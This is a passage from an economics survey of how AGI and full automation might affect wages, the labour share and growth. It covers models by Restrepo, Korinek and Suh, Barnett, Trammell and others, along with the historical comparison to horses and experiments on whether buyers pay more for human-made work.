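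Wages do not fall in Korinek and Suh's model either if they are measured from Restrepo's starting point, when machines can do nothing. The wage starts at 0.5, rises to 1.40 while people are scarce and have machines to work with, then collapses back to 0.5. In the table with ten machines per worker, it likewise rises from 1 to 6.8 and returns to 1.

Wages can be higher in Restrepo's model than in Korinek and Suh's because some work is harder for machines than other work. Korinek and Suh assume that a machine equals a worker in every task it can do, so under full automation a worker is worth exactly one machine. In Restrepo's model, people can move to the work that is hardest for machines, which raises their pay above what it would be in an economy without machines. Neither model shows that the average worker would be better off than now.

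Restrepo's argument works for today's economy if the workers take their machines with them into the zone. In that case, the combined income of the workers and the existing machines cannot fall. Korinek and Suh's simulation starts with 4.6 machines per worker. Full automation lowers the wage from 1.40 to 0.5 but raises the income those 4.6 machines earn from 0.73 to 2.3. A worker who owned an equal share of the original machines would gain about 31%, while a worker who owned none would lose 64%.

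### When cheap capital protects wages

Some economists think new technology of any kind is unlikely to lower average wages. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) show that new technology raises the average real wage as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Their result assumes a constant interest rate, competitive markets and constant returns to scale. Most data show that investment goods have been getting cheaper.

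The proof for an economy with one good is short. Under constant returns, wages are what is left of output after paying for materials and capital:

total wages = output − materials − (interest rate + depreciation) × capital

Better technology produces more from the same inputs. If the interest rate stays the same, the owners of a given machine receive no more than before, so the gain has to go to workers. Extra machines don't reduce what workers receive, since their owners get only what each machine adds to output. The labour share may still fall if the number of machines rises a lot.

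Caselli and Manning acknowledge that the average wage can rise while most workers lose. They prove that at least one group must gain, but the others may not. If people can choose their occupations freely, however, wages don't diverge between occupations and everybody gains. The published version, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), claims only that a fall in everyone's wages is "unlikely".

The economist Herbert Simon reached the central result in 1965, according to Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019). He thought wages could fall only if new methods needed so much more capital that interest rates rose sharply.

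Wages collapse in the same way in Korinek and Suh's simulation. At the start, a machine earns about 16% of its cost a year, or 6% after depreciation. Under full automation it earns 50%, or 40% after depreciation. With the original 4.6 machines per worker, full automation raises output by 0.66 but raises the payment to the machines' owners by 1.57, so the wage falls by the difference, about 0.90.

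Normally, people would build more machines until such returns fell, as the return on ovens falls when there are too few bakers. But a machine that needs nobody to run it produces half its cost every year however many others there are, so more saving doesn't lower the return. Caselli and Manning's interest rate cannot stay constant in that economy, so their theorem does not apply to it. The theorem is a good guide to partial automation in the long run, when investors have had time to respond, but it doesn't settle what happens under full automation.

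Even under partial automation, the return on capital may stay high for a long time. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Uneven Growth* that automation raises the return on wealth and that wages can stagnate as a result. In their model, people supply more savings only at a higher interest rate. According to slides in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, workers then suffer from too little investment rather than too much. This holds only while machines still need people.

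All three results also assume that the economy can produce more of everything except people, so they do not cover limits on land, energy or minerals.

### If some physical work stays with people

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies to Restrepo that robots may never do all essential physical work. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that machines find many things hard that people find easy, such as seeing, moving and handling objects. Bara divides work into a mental part and a physical part and combines them as

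Y = A × (mental work)^(1 − β) × (physical work)^β

Here β, which is unrelated to Restrepo's β, is the share of spending that goes to physical work. If machines do all the mental work and people do all the physical work, the labour share stays at β forever. Wages then rise in proportion to output, however much compute there is.

The share stays constant because the chosen formula sets σ between the two kinds of work at 1. If σ were below 1, physical work would be a bottleneck, and almost all income would eventually go to the people doing it, but if it were above 1, their share would shrink to nothing.

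Bara's result requires that robots can never do some essential physical task at any price, or that compute stops growing. It is not enough for robots to be expensive or far behind. In the paper's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as mental work, each kind gets half of all spending, and compute grows by 22% a year. Machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92, when the labour share drops to zero. If compute doubled every year, they would take over the physical work after about 27 years. These dates mean little, because the example pairs the world's compute with only about 500,000 full-time workers.

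Restrepo's model lets automation costs differ by any amount between tasks and assumes only that they are finite, although Bara describes it as assuming the same cost for all tasks. The disagreement is therefore about whether some tasks are impossible for machines. There is no obvious reason why a robot could never fit a pipe or lift a patient, since human bodies do both. A legal ban on machines in certain jobs could have the same effect as impossibility while it lasted.

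Very expensive robots would be good for wages, even if machines could do every task at a finite cost. In Bara's example, the wage starts to rise once people have moved entirely into physical work, and keeps rising until robots become worth using. By then it is about 3,000 times its starting level, and by Restrepo's formula it stays there while the labour share goes to zero. The 3,000 figure depends on a guess that physical work needs ten million times the compute, and it applies only to people who can do that work.

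## Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

Restrepo's proof that workers as a group do not lose from AGI assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production also needs land or energy, because people who set up a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for those inputs. Wages could then fall even below the *subsistence wage*, which is just enough to keep a person alive.

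In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guesses that wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below that level within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People who could not live on their wages might still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

### What happens if land is fixed

Before the Industrial Revolution, farmland was scarce and technology improved slowly, so population growth pushed wages down towards subsistence. Barnett argues that AGI would act like an enormous increase in population, because firms could build more AGIs and machines but not more land.

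Barnett's formula, with illustrative exponents filled in, is:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

L is the amount of labour, counting people and AGIs together. K is other capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. The wage is the marginal product of labour:

wage = 0.6 × A × K^0.3 × W^0.1 ÷ L^0.4

If labour (L) and capital (K) both grow a thousandfold while land stays the same, output grows about 500-fold and the wage falls by half. Doubling the level of technology (A) restores the wage. A forecast of falling wages therefore depends on technology improving too slowly to offset the fixed supply of land. If labour and capital grow by 10% a year, A has to improve by about 1% a year to keep the wage steady. If they double every year, A has to improve by about 7% a year.

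Barnett expects better technology to raise wages at first by more than additional AGI workers lower them, because AGIs would also do research. This would probably last for many years after firms start using AGI widely. But technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AGI workers lowers wages.

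In an economy with only human workers, the cost of subsistence sets a floor on wages, because workers who cannot afford food die and labour becomes scarcer. AGI would remove that floor, because firms would keep adding AGIs as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. Barnett expects an AGI to do more work per unit of energy than a person, if only because it doesn't get tired.

The limits of technology are a good reason to expect low wages eventually, but they are little help in predicting wages over the next 20 or even 100 years. Suppose labour and capital double every year for 20 years while technology does not improve. By the formula, an hourly wage of $30 falls to $7.50, which is a disaster for most workers but well above bare subsistence. If labour alone doubles every year, and factories, roads and railways do not grow at all, the wage falls to about 12 cents. Barnett considers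 a milder version of this plausible, since the world's stock of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental job. But Barnett also notes that AGIs could speed up construction. The odds of wages falling below the cost of living in the first 20 years therefore depend much more on how far ordinary capital lags behind AGI than on land.

The formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution σ between land and everything else is 1. Other values give very different wages. In each row below, land starts with a tenth of all income, and labour and capital grow a thousandfold:

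| σ between land and everything else | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 816 times as high | −10% |
| 1 | 501 times as high | −50% |
| 0.5 | 10 times as high | −99.99% |

In the last row, land is a bottleneck and its owners end up with 99% of all income.

In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that any such shortage would last, arguing that firms would redesign their products around whatever was scarce. Byrnes adds that brains run on sugar, water and oxygen, so intelligence needs no rare materials, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. This is a reasonable case for a high σ over the next few decades, but Barnett's argument covers a much longer period, in which AGIs might fill most of the usable land in the solar system.

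A fixed supply of land hurts people who own none of it, though Restrepo points out that the combined income from work and land would still rise. In Barnett's formula with σ at 1, if workers start with 60 units of income and landowners with 10, the thousandfold expansion leaves workers with 30 and landowners with about 5,000. If every worker owned an equal plot, everybody would be about 70 times richer. A worker who rents would lose half their pay, and the remaining half would rent only a thousandth as much land as their full pay did before. Food and housing need land, so such a worker could be much closer to subsistence than a 50% pay cut suggests.

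### Trammell's conditions for falling wages

The economist Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that theory alone cannot settle whether full automation raises or lowers wages. In the simplest models, wages reliably fall only if machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people and there are decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the people and machines less than doubles output. A fixed supply of land causes decreasing returns. Barnett replied that these are almost exactly the conditions in his own essay, and that he finds them plausible in the long run.

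Trammell considers the pull of natural resources on wages weak for now, because their owners receive a small share of income. That share is a good guide to the effect of small expansions. With σ at 0.5 and land's share at 10%, doubling labour and capital lowers the wage by 17%. Trammell limits the claim to economies not too far from today's, and the table shows that the share is a bad guide to the effect of a thousandfold expansion.

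Without decreasing returns, a common argument that wages would be low fails. The argument is that no one would hire people at a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that a kilowatt-hour would then produce a lot of valuable goods, so the owners of power plants could charge a lot for it. The argument is correct for a single industry. If robots entered only translation, translations would become cheap and translators would earn less. But if robots expanded every industry at once, translators' customers would also have more to offer in exchange.

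Trammell also disputes the low wage that Korinek and Suh calculate for a fully automated economy. They start from a formula fitted to today's economy and raise one parameter until machines and people become perfect substitutes, while holding a second parameter fixed. Trammell sees no particular reason to hold the second parameter fixed, and changing it could give almost any wage.

But Trammell also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. Investors can use capital to equip workers, or they can put it into factories that run without people. If those factories become four times as productive, capital moves there until workers have so little equipment that each unit of it earns four times as much as before. If equipment receives a third of the income in the workers' part of the economy, each worker ends up with an eighth of their previous equipment and half their previous wage.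 Workers would then need technology that made them twice as productive to earn their old wage.

Caselli and Manning's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a constant interest rate, and here the return on capital quadruples. In the comments, Trammell suggested that this effect might make him more pessimistic about wages than Barnett is.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists answer forecasts like Barnett's with comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) makes perhaps the best version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, because he grants that AI may become better than people at every task.

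In Smith's example, an hour of a unit of computing power can produce either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor can produce $200 worth of medical care in an hour. Using the computing power for medicine would forgo $1,000, so it goes to engineering and the doctor keeps the job, despite producing a fifth as much. Smith argues that this still holds as computing power grows, because a richer society also has more uses for AI, and the least valuable ones always remain for people. If average income reached $10 million a year, people would happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

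*What will remain for people to do* likewise accepts that machines may not do every task, even if they could do each one better than people. But this does not determine how much people would be paid. The AI in Smith's example does five times as much medical work as the doctor, so the doctor can never charge more than a fifth of the price of the computing power. At a price of $2,000, that limit is $400, which allows a $200 fee. If the price fell to $10, the limit would be $2, and the doctor would be unable to live on it despite still having a comparative advantage in medicine.

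The principle does guarantee that people who trade with AGIs and their owners do at least as well as they would without trading. This protects a community with its own farms and workshops, but it is nearly worthless to a worker who has no land or tools and could produce almost nothing alone.

In Restrepo's model, the division of labour in Smith's example would not last if medicine is bottleneck work, because firms would eventually use compute there too. When one country is much larger than its trading partner, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, which the smaller country has to accept. AGI would be in the large country's position, so textbook examples in which both countries specialise are misleading here.

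The wage then depends on the price of compute. Smith expects that price to keep rising as society gets richer. In Restrepo's model without scientific progress, the price falls as compute accumulates, at least where a shortage of compute limits automation, and then settles above zero. Smith is therefore right that abundant compute doesn't have to make human work worthless, but abundance alone doesn't raise wages forever. Better technology would push the price of compute up and a fixed supply of land would push it down, which is the same race Barnett describes.

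Smith's position is closer to Barnett's than the title of his essay suggests. He calls high wages possible but not guaranteed, and notes that people and AI both need energy. If owners of AI could turn energy directly into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent this. He also doubts they would need to, because chip factories are another bottleneck, and the cost of building one doubles about every four years. That rising cost is weak evidence of scarcity, since each new factory also makes far more computing power and the price of computing has kept falling. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he added that it amounts to a case for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

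### Why both sides find the answer obvious

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Byrnes traces the argument to two principles. Economists have good historical reasons to believe both, but the principles contradict each other when applied to AGI.

One principle is that labour keeps its value when a country's population grows. Wages may dip for a while, but people find new things to do, because there is no fixed "lump of labour" to share out. The other is that when demand for a manufactured good such as socks rises, its price may rise for a while but then comes back down, often below where it started, as factories expand and methods improve.

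AGI would do the work of a person, but it could be manufactured like any other product. People who think of it mainly as a worker expect its labour to stay valuable, along with human labour, while people who think of it as a product expect its price to fall towards the cost of making it. Byrnes guesses that this price would be well under $0.10 for an hour of work, and a person who had to compete with it would not earn enough to buy food.

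Byrnes argues that the price of labor depends on whether firms build AGIs faster than they find new uses for them. Suppose a robot costs $10,000 to build, and its work sells for $30 an hour, 8,000 hours a year. It earns 24 times its cost in the first year, so investors build as many as they can. While robots are still scarce, a person who does the same work also earns $30 an hour, however little the robot costs to make. The wage falls once there are so many robots that only less valuable work is left for the next one.

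Profits like these would make the economy grow by much more than 100% a year, by Byrnes's estimate. Most economists reject such growth as absurd, also for good historical reasons. Anyone who rejects it has to give up one of the two principles, and wages depend on which one. If the world runs out of valuable new uses for AGI, the price of its work falls and human wages fall with it. If firms cannot expand production quickly, AGI stays expensive and human wages stay higher.

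### The comparison with horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whom machines made worthless. In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief used their decline to illustrate what he expected to happen to people, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

New machines seemed to be good for horses until the tractor arrived. Albrecht's *You are not a horse* puts the number of horses in the United States at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, as railways spread across the country. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) counts 26.7 million horses and mules on American farms at the peak in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960, when farmers had more than 4.5 million tractors.

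The history of horses supports two of the pessimists' points. Eighty years of growing demand for horses did not show that demand would last. Comparative advantage did not save them either. They were still better at pulling things than at anything else, but "at the margin the horse was not worth its feed and care", according to Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015).

It does not support Barnett's argument about land, however. Tractors need no pasture, so they freed land rather than using it up. White notes in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that draft animals ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow. The cropland that fed American horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and Olmstead and Rhode think the freed land almost certainly lowered crop prices. Smith says the resources that became too expensive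 were city land for stables and the human time needed to care for horses. Farm horses disappeared even though their food was probably getting cheaper, because tractors did the same work for less.

Horses also had, in Albrecht's words, "basically one job". Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the tractor had displaced about 1.7 million farm workers too by 1960, but White describes how people leaving farms found work in factories and services. Being able to change jobs protects people only while there is other work that machines cannot do more cheaply.

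Under full automation, people would still differ from horses politically and legally. A horse's owner decided whether it was worth feeding, and farmers who bought tractors had little reason to breed more horses. People are not anyone's property, and many of them own land, houses or shares that would gain value from the machines that made their work worthless. People can also vote, and *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) recounts Leontief's remark that horses with a vote might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress".

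Unlike horses, people also buy things, but people without wages can do so only if they have some other income. Companies can also sell to the owners of machines, to governments and to each other. People's role as customers therefore does not prove, as some claim, that companies would have to keep them from becoming poor.

By 1999 the United States again had about 5.3 million horses and similar animals, almost all of them kept for recreation. People may likewise go on paying other people for company, sport or entertainment. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay enough to live on.

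## Whether people would keep paying for human work

A robot might one day play the violin as well as any person, but it could not replace a human violinist for listeners who care that a person is playing. Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic". Likely examples include live music, sport, hospitality and some kinds of care. If therapy is one of them, the patient is paying partly for the therapist to be human. Restrepo's model excludes such goods because it assumes that enough compute could make up for a therapist's warmth.

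The technology analyst Ben Thompson made the case for such goods in January 2026, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He was replying to "Capital in the 22nd Century", in which Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect nearly all income to go to the owners of machines. Thompson thinks people will want other people even if robots do every job better. He argues that listeners enjoy a podcast partly because a particular person made it, mistakes included. He expects that most people will prefer human lovers to robots, and that mass-produced gifts will not impress anyone they court. He also expects good AI art to make human art more valuable.

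Thompson also accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency. They worry that people will resent inequality even when everyone has plenty. Thompson argues that if envy persists in an age of robots, the desire for human company should too, so there should still be a market for human work.

He admits that this may be wishful thinking, since he makes podcasts for a living. He is encouraging his daughter to pursue art, but he is also saving capital for her. His examples are also weak evidence that people would pay for human work, because people get most of their love and company from friends and family, who don't charge for it.

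### How a mild taste for human work could dominate spending

Trammell takes the argument seriously enough to put it into a formula. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that people get satisfaction u from machine-made goods K and human work L:

u = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here e is about 2.718. As K grows, the first part rises towards 10 without passing it, and the second part rises towards 1 in the same way. Human work can therefore add at most a tenth of what machines can, and people can live well without it.

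Prices follow the satisfaction people get from one more unit, just as wages follow the output from one more hour. One more unit is worth 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for human work. The number of people stays the same, so L stays at 1 while machines multiply:

| Machine goods (K) | Value of one more unit of machine goods | Value of one more unit of human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
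| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

The labour share is the fraction of total spending that goes to human work, where spending on each good is its value times its quantity. At K = 5, people spend 5 × 0.067, or about 0.34, on machine goods and 0.37 on human work, so the labour share is about half. By K = 10, they have so many machine goods that another is worth almost nothing to them. Human work then provides only 6% of their satisfaction but receives 99% of their spending. The wage for one unit of human work also rises, from a tenth of a unit of machine goods at K = 1 to about 810 units at K = 10.

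Even if the taste for human work were much weaker than this, and human work could add at most 0.1 to satisfaction instead of 1, the labour share at K = 10 would still be 89%. The share stays high because satisfaction from machine goods has a ceiling, so people with even a weak taste for human work eventually spend most of their income on it.

Standard growth models leave out this possibility because they have a single product, "output", which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. In these models, labour keeps a high share of income only if it remains a bottleneck in making machines as well as in producing what people consume, which is implausible once robots build robots. Trammell would model machines and consumption separately, so that machines can multiply while the supply of human concerts stays fixed, and the price of machines can fall relative to the price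 of a concert ticket.

Patel, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, doesn't see why sports and restaurants would "bottleneck the Dyson sphere", a vast array of energy collectors around a star. They don't have to in Trammell's example, where the labour share gets so high because nothing limits what the machines can produce.

Most growth models also assume that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. In Trammell's example, human work is a luxury. When K is 5, a person with less than 38% of the average budget buys only machine goods, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on human work. A model with fixed proportions leaves out the shift in spending toward human work as everybody gets richer.

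### Why Trammell still expects the labour share to fall

Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably approach zero. His example treats everything machines make as a single product that people tire of, and he doubts they will tire of all of it.

Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and patented products. People might spend the money they no longer need for ordinary goods on any of these instead. Human performance does not currently have a larger share of the economy than they do. Americans spend 1.1% of GDP on arts, entertainment and recreation, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP, while mining alone accounts for 1.2%.

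Contests such as war could absorb any number of machines. An army needs more robots if its enemy has more, so both sides can go on buying them long after they have enough of everything else. In what Trammell considers a natural central case, doubling the supply of a good used in contests halves its price, so its share of spending stays constant. Even that would limit labour's share of income. If people always spent as much on contests as on human work, labour could never get more than half. If the larger army almost always wins, an extra robot never loses its value, and military spending could eventually take up almost the whole economy. Lawsuits, marketing and computer security are contests too, but not all of them work like war. Once the evidence in a lawsuit is thoroughly prepared, more legal work may hardly change the verdict, in which case its share of spending would shrink.

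Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Today most work goes into things like shirts and electricity, which people can use while doing something else. A concert takes up the evening. Trammell changes the formula to include this cost, with L now standing for the share of people's time that they spend on human-made goods and N for the quality of what machines offer:

u = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^−K) + L

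Time with machine-made goods is worth N × (1 − e^−K), and time with human-made goods is worth 1. Once the value of time with machine-made goods rises above 1, people spend no time on human-made goods, even if they are free. Trammell compares this to rich people who prefer a driverless Waymo taxi and would not ride with an Uber driver even if the ride were free. The formula is too stark because it gives every hour the same value, while somebody who has spent all day with machines may well want a change. But it shows that scarcity cannot keep up the price of something people no longer have time for.

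The most important objection is that machines will invent new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, Trammell suggests, could have predicted that singers would eventually receive nearly all spending, because people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses can replace. Inventions raise the ceiling on satisfaction, which was fixed at 10 in the original example:

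u = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

If inventions raise N in step with K, the labour share falls from 9% when both are 10 to 1% when both are 100 and 0.1% when both are 1,000. People with the same taste for human work spent 99% of their money on it in the first example, but here they spend almost none. So the forecast depends on whether people tire of existing machine goods faster than AI comes up with new ones.

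The demand for human work may also depend on what the richest people want. Someone who wants to settle other planets, or to create as many happy artificial minds as possible, may never have enough machines. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell argued that such people will save more than those who are content, and so end up with most of the wealth. Even a few of them could then push the labour share towards zero.

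### Performers or nurses

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, describes a "relational sector" in which a person's attention or presence is part of what the customer buys. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff. The sector is much larger than the performing arts, and Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. Even a doctor might belong to it if machines did all the tests and paperwork but patients would pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. Imas counts nearly 50 million people in the United States working in these kinds of services.

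As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on such services. Imas cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75% of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Rich households today also spend especially heavily on restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas concludes that labour will keep a substantial share of income, though possibly a smaller one than now.

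Trammell replied in the comments that this comparison holds the list of available goods fixed. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still get almost nothing. In his view, predicting future spending from what today's billionaires buy is like predicting what an ordinary American buys now from what a medieval lord bought.

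This reply is strong for singers but weaker for nurses and teachers, who account for far more than a negligible share of spending. But hospitals and schools employ people mainly because machines cannot yet do the work, so the 50 million figure is closer to an upper limit on how many of today's jobs a preference for humans could protect than to an estimate of how many it would protect.

The type of work also affects who gets the money. Millions of people can watch the same football match, so a few players can serve the whole world, while a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time. Trammell points out that a few top entertainers could keep the labour share well above zero while everyone else's wages shrink as a fraction of GDP.

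In a hypothetical economy with 100 workers, labour's share of income might stay at 60% while one star worker earns 50% of all income, leaving 10% for the other 99. If all 100 had previously split the 60% equally, output would have to grow about sixfold for the other 99 to earn as much as before.

### What buyers pay for now

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market to test whether buyers will pay more for human work. Some participants designed computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games with no human help. Other participants then said how much they would pay, with real money at stake, to play each game for at least a minute. In the first study, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for those of human amateurs. In a later study, professional designers' games did better than amateurs' games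 but worse than the AI's.

Knowing who had designed each game made no detectable difference to the advantage of the AI's games, which was 6.8 cents among buyers who didn't know and 6.0 cents among those who did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human-designed games either.

This is good evidence against a strong, general preference for human-made products, but an AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers were choosing between AI products with and without a human's ideas. The designers were also strangers whom the buyers never met. Conlon and Schwardmann note that familiarity with the maker might matter more than a label, and that their result may not apply to markets with stars, such as music and books.

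People judge AI work more harshly when asked for their opinion than when deciding what to pay for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled AI-generated, but they were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. Surveys that only ask people what they think of AI art may therefore exaggerate how much human artists will earn.

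People seem to care more about whether art is human-made when they can compare it with AI art. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports two experiments. People who rated works separately did not reliably prefer human art, but those who had to choose between two works tended to prefer the human one. In earlier experiments reported in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued art labelled human-made more when they saw it beside art labelled AI-made, roughly as Thompson predicts.

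Uniqueness also matters. In an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more, apparently because they felt that an AI could always make another. This suggests there would be a market for rare human-made objects, but it is less encouraging for employment, because part of their extra value comes from their scarcity.

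A premium for human work also requires buyers to know what they are buying. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which people tried to pick out the human-made pictures among 50. The median score was 60%, while guessing would give about 50%. The 9,152 people who judged their own favourite were 22 percentage points more likely to believe a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those who most disliked AI art, at least a third chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. Without reliable labels, some of the money people intend for human artists would be spent on AI-made art. For this reason, *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for systems to verify human work.

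Care and hospitality have less need of labels because a patient can usually see that a nurse is human. These fields offer the strongest case for lasting human work but the least evidence. Imas cites Starbucks, which decided that cutting staff and automating more of its coffee-making was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. But its chief executive also credited ceramic cups and better seats, and customers may simply have wanted better service.

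Imas told Patel that economists "don't have any data" on which jobs are relational. He proposes asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human doing one task, such as delivering a diagnosis.

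## How much growth automation can bring, and how soon

Whether workers gain or lose from a falling labour share depends on how much output grows. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists estimates that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth.

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones points out that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without raising the rate. They may have kept growth from slowing, and AI may only do the same. But unlike earlier inventions, AI might also produce further machines and inventions with little human help.

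### Machines that make machines, and machines that make ideas

Today, a shortage of workers soon limits how much growth investment in machines can bring, so lasting growth has to come from technology that makes workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that this limit disappears once machines can do all the work of production.

Suppose a fully automatic factory produces goods worth half its own cost each year. If the owners turn 40% of those goods into new factories, and 5% of the old factories wear out, the number of factories grows by 15% a year (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05) and doubles about every five years, without any new inventions. If inventions then double what each factory produces, growth rises to 35% a year, and it keeps rising as long as factories keep improving. Trammell and Korinek find that, under the usual assumptions about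 preferences, growth would keep accelerating even if people saved less as they got richer, because the return on saving rises too.

A fixed supply of land would slow growth. If landowners receive 5% of income and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is 1, growth settles at 20 times the rate at which technology improves. In an economy that still needs workers and pays a third of its income to capital, the multiple is only 1.5. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy therefore grows by 20% a year in the first case and 1.5% in the second. If σ is below 1, land eventually stops growth altogether, but Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

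Rapid growth in the number of machines does not guarantee rapid growth in consumption. If robots can build robots, but consumer goods still need human work and the elasticity of substitution between robots and human work (σ) is below 1, the number of robots grows rapidly while consumption grows only as fast as human productivity.

Machines can also speed up growth by doing research. New ideas raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. So far this loop has not caused runaway growth, partly because ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that research spending has to grow by 3% a year to keep the stock of ideas growing by 1%.

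In their model, a number called Φ (phi) measures the strength of the whole loop. If output rises by 1%, the extra research and investment eventually raise it by another Φ%, which leads to a further rise, and so on. When machines take over more and more tasks but never quite all of them, the long-run result is:

growth in income per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

| Φ | Long-run growth if the population grows by 1% a year |
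|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% a year |
| 0.95 | 19% a year |
| Above 1 | No steady rate, because each round of gains is bigger than the last |

In the last case, income becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a *singularity*. Income cannot actually become infinite, so a singularity in a model means that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

AI could raise Φ by doing research that now needs people. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one field of research helps another, as when better software helps to design better chips. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends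 in AI, a singularity arrives within six years once AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

Trammell and Korinek find that even if AI automates research, growth could stay within bounds if research has limits that more AI researchers cannot overcome. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of its research tasks AI performs, how good AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Drug discovery plausibly has strong bottlenecks. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, cut months of work to hours, but AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that drug approvals had not become any faster.

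### Why unlimited software would add only about 2%

The case against explosive growth is that the slowest-improving tasks hold back the rest, which happens whenever σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Economists often illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if AI made software unlimited. The answer is easiest to see when σ is 0.5. The CES formula from the task model then becomes:

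1/Y = 1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/yₙ

Here A is 1, and each term's share of the right-hand side equals that task's share of spending. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. If its quantity becomes infinite, its term drops to zero and the right-hand side shrinks by 2%. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. For other values of σ, the formula is:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

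where s is the share of spending on the tasks that become unlimited. The same formula covers a much bigger change, in which AI makes half of all the work people do unlimited. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, so s is a third.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

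These are one-off gains, though they could take many years to arrive. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, cites the 19% figure as a reason to expect modest effects for a decade or two.

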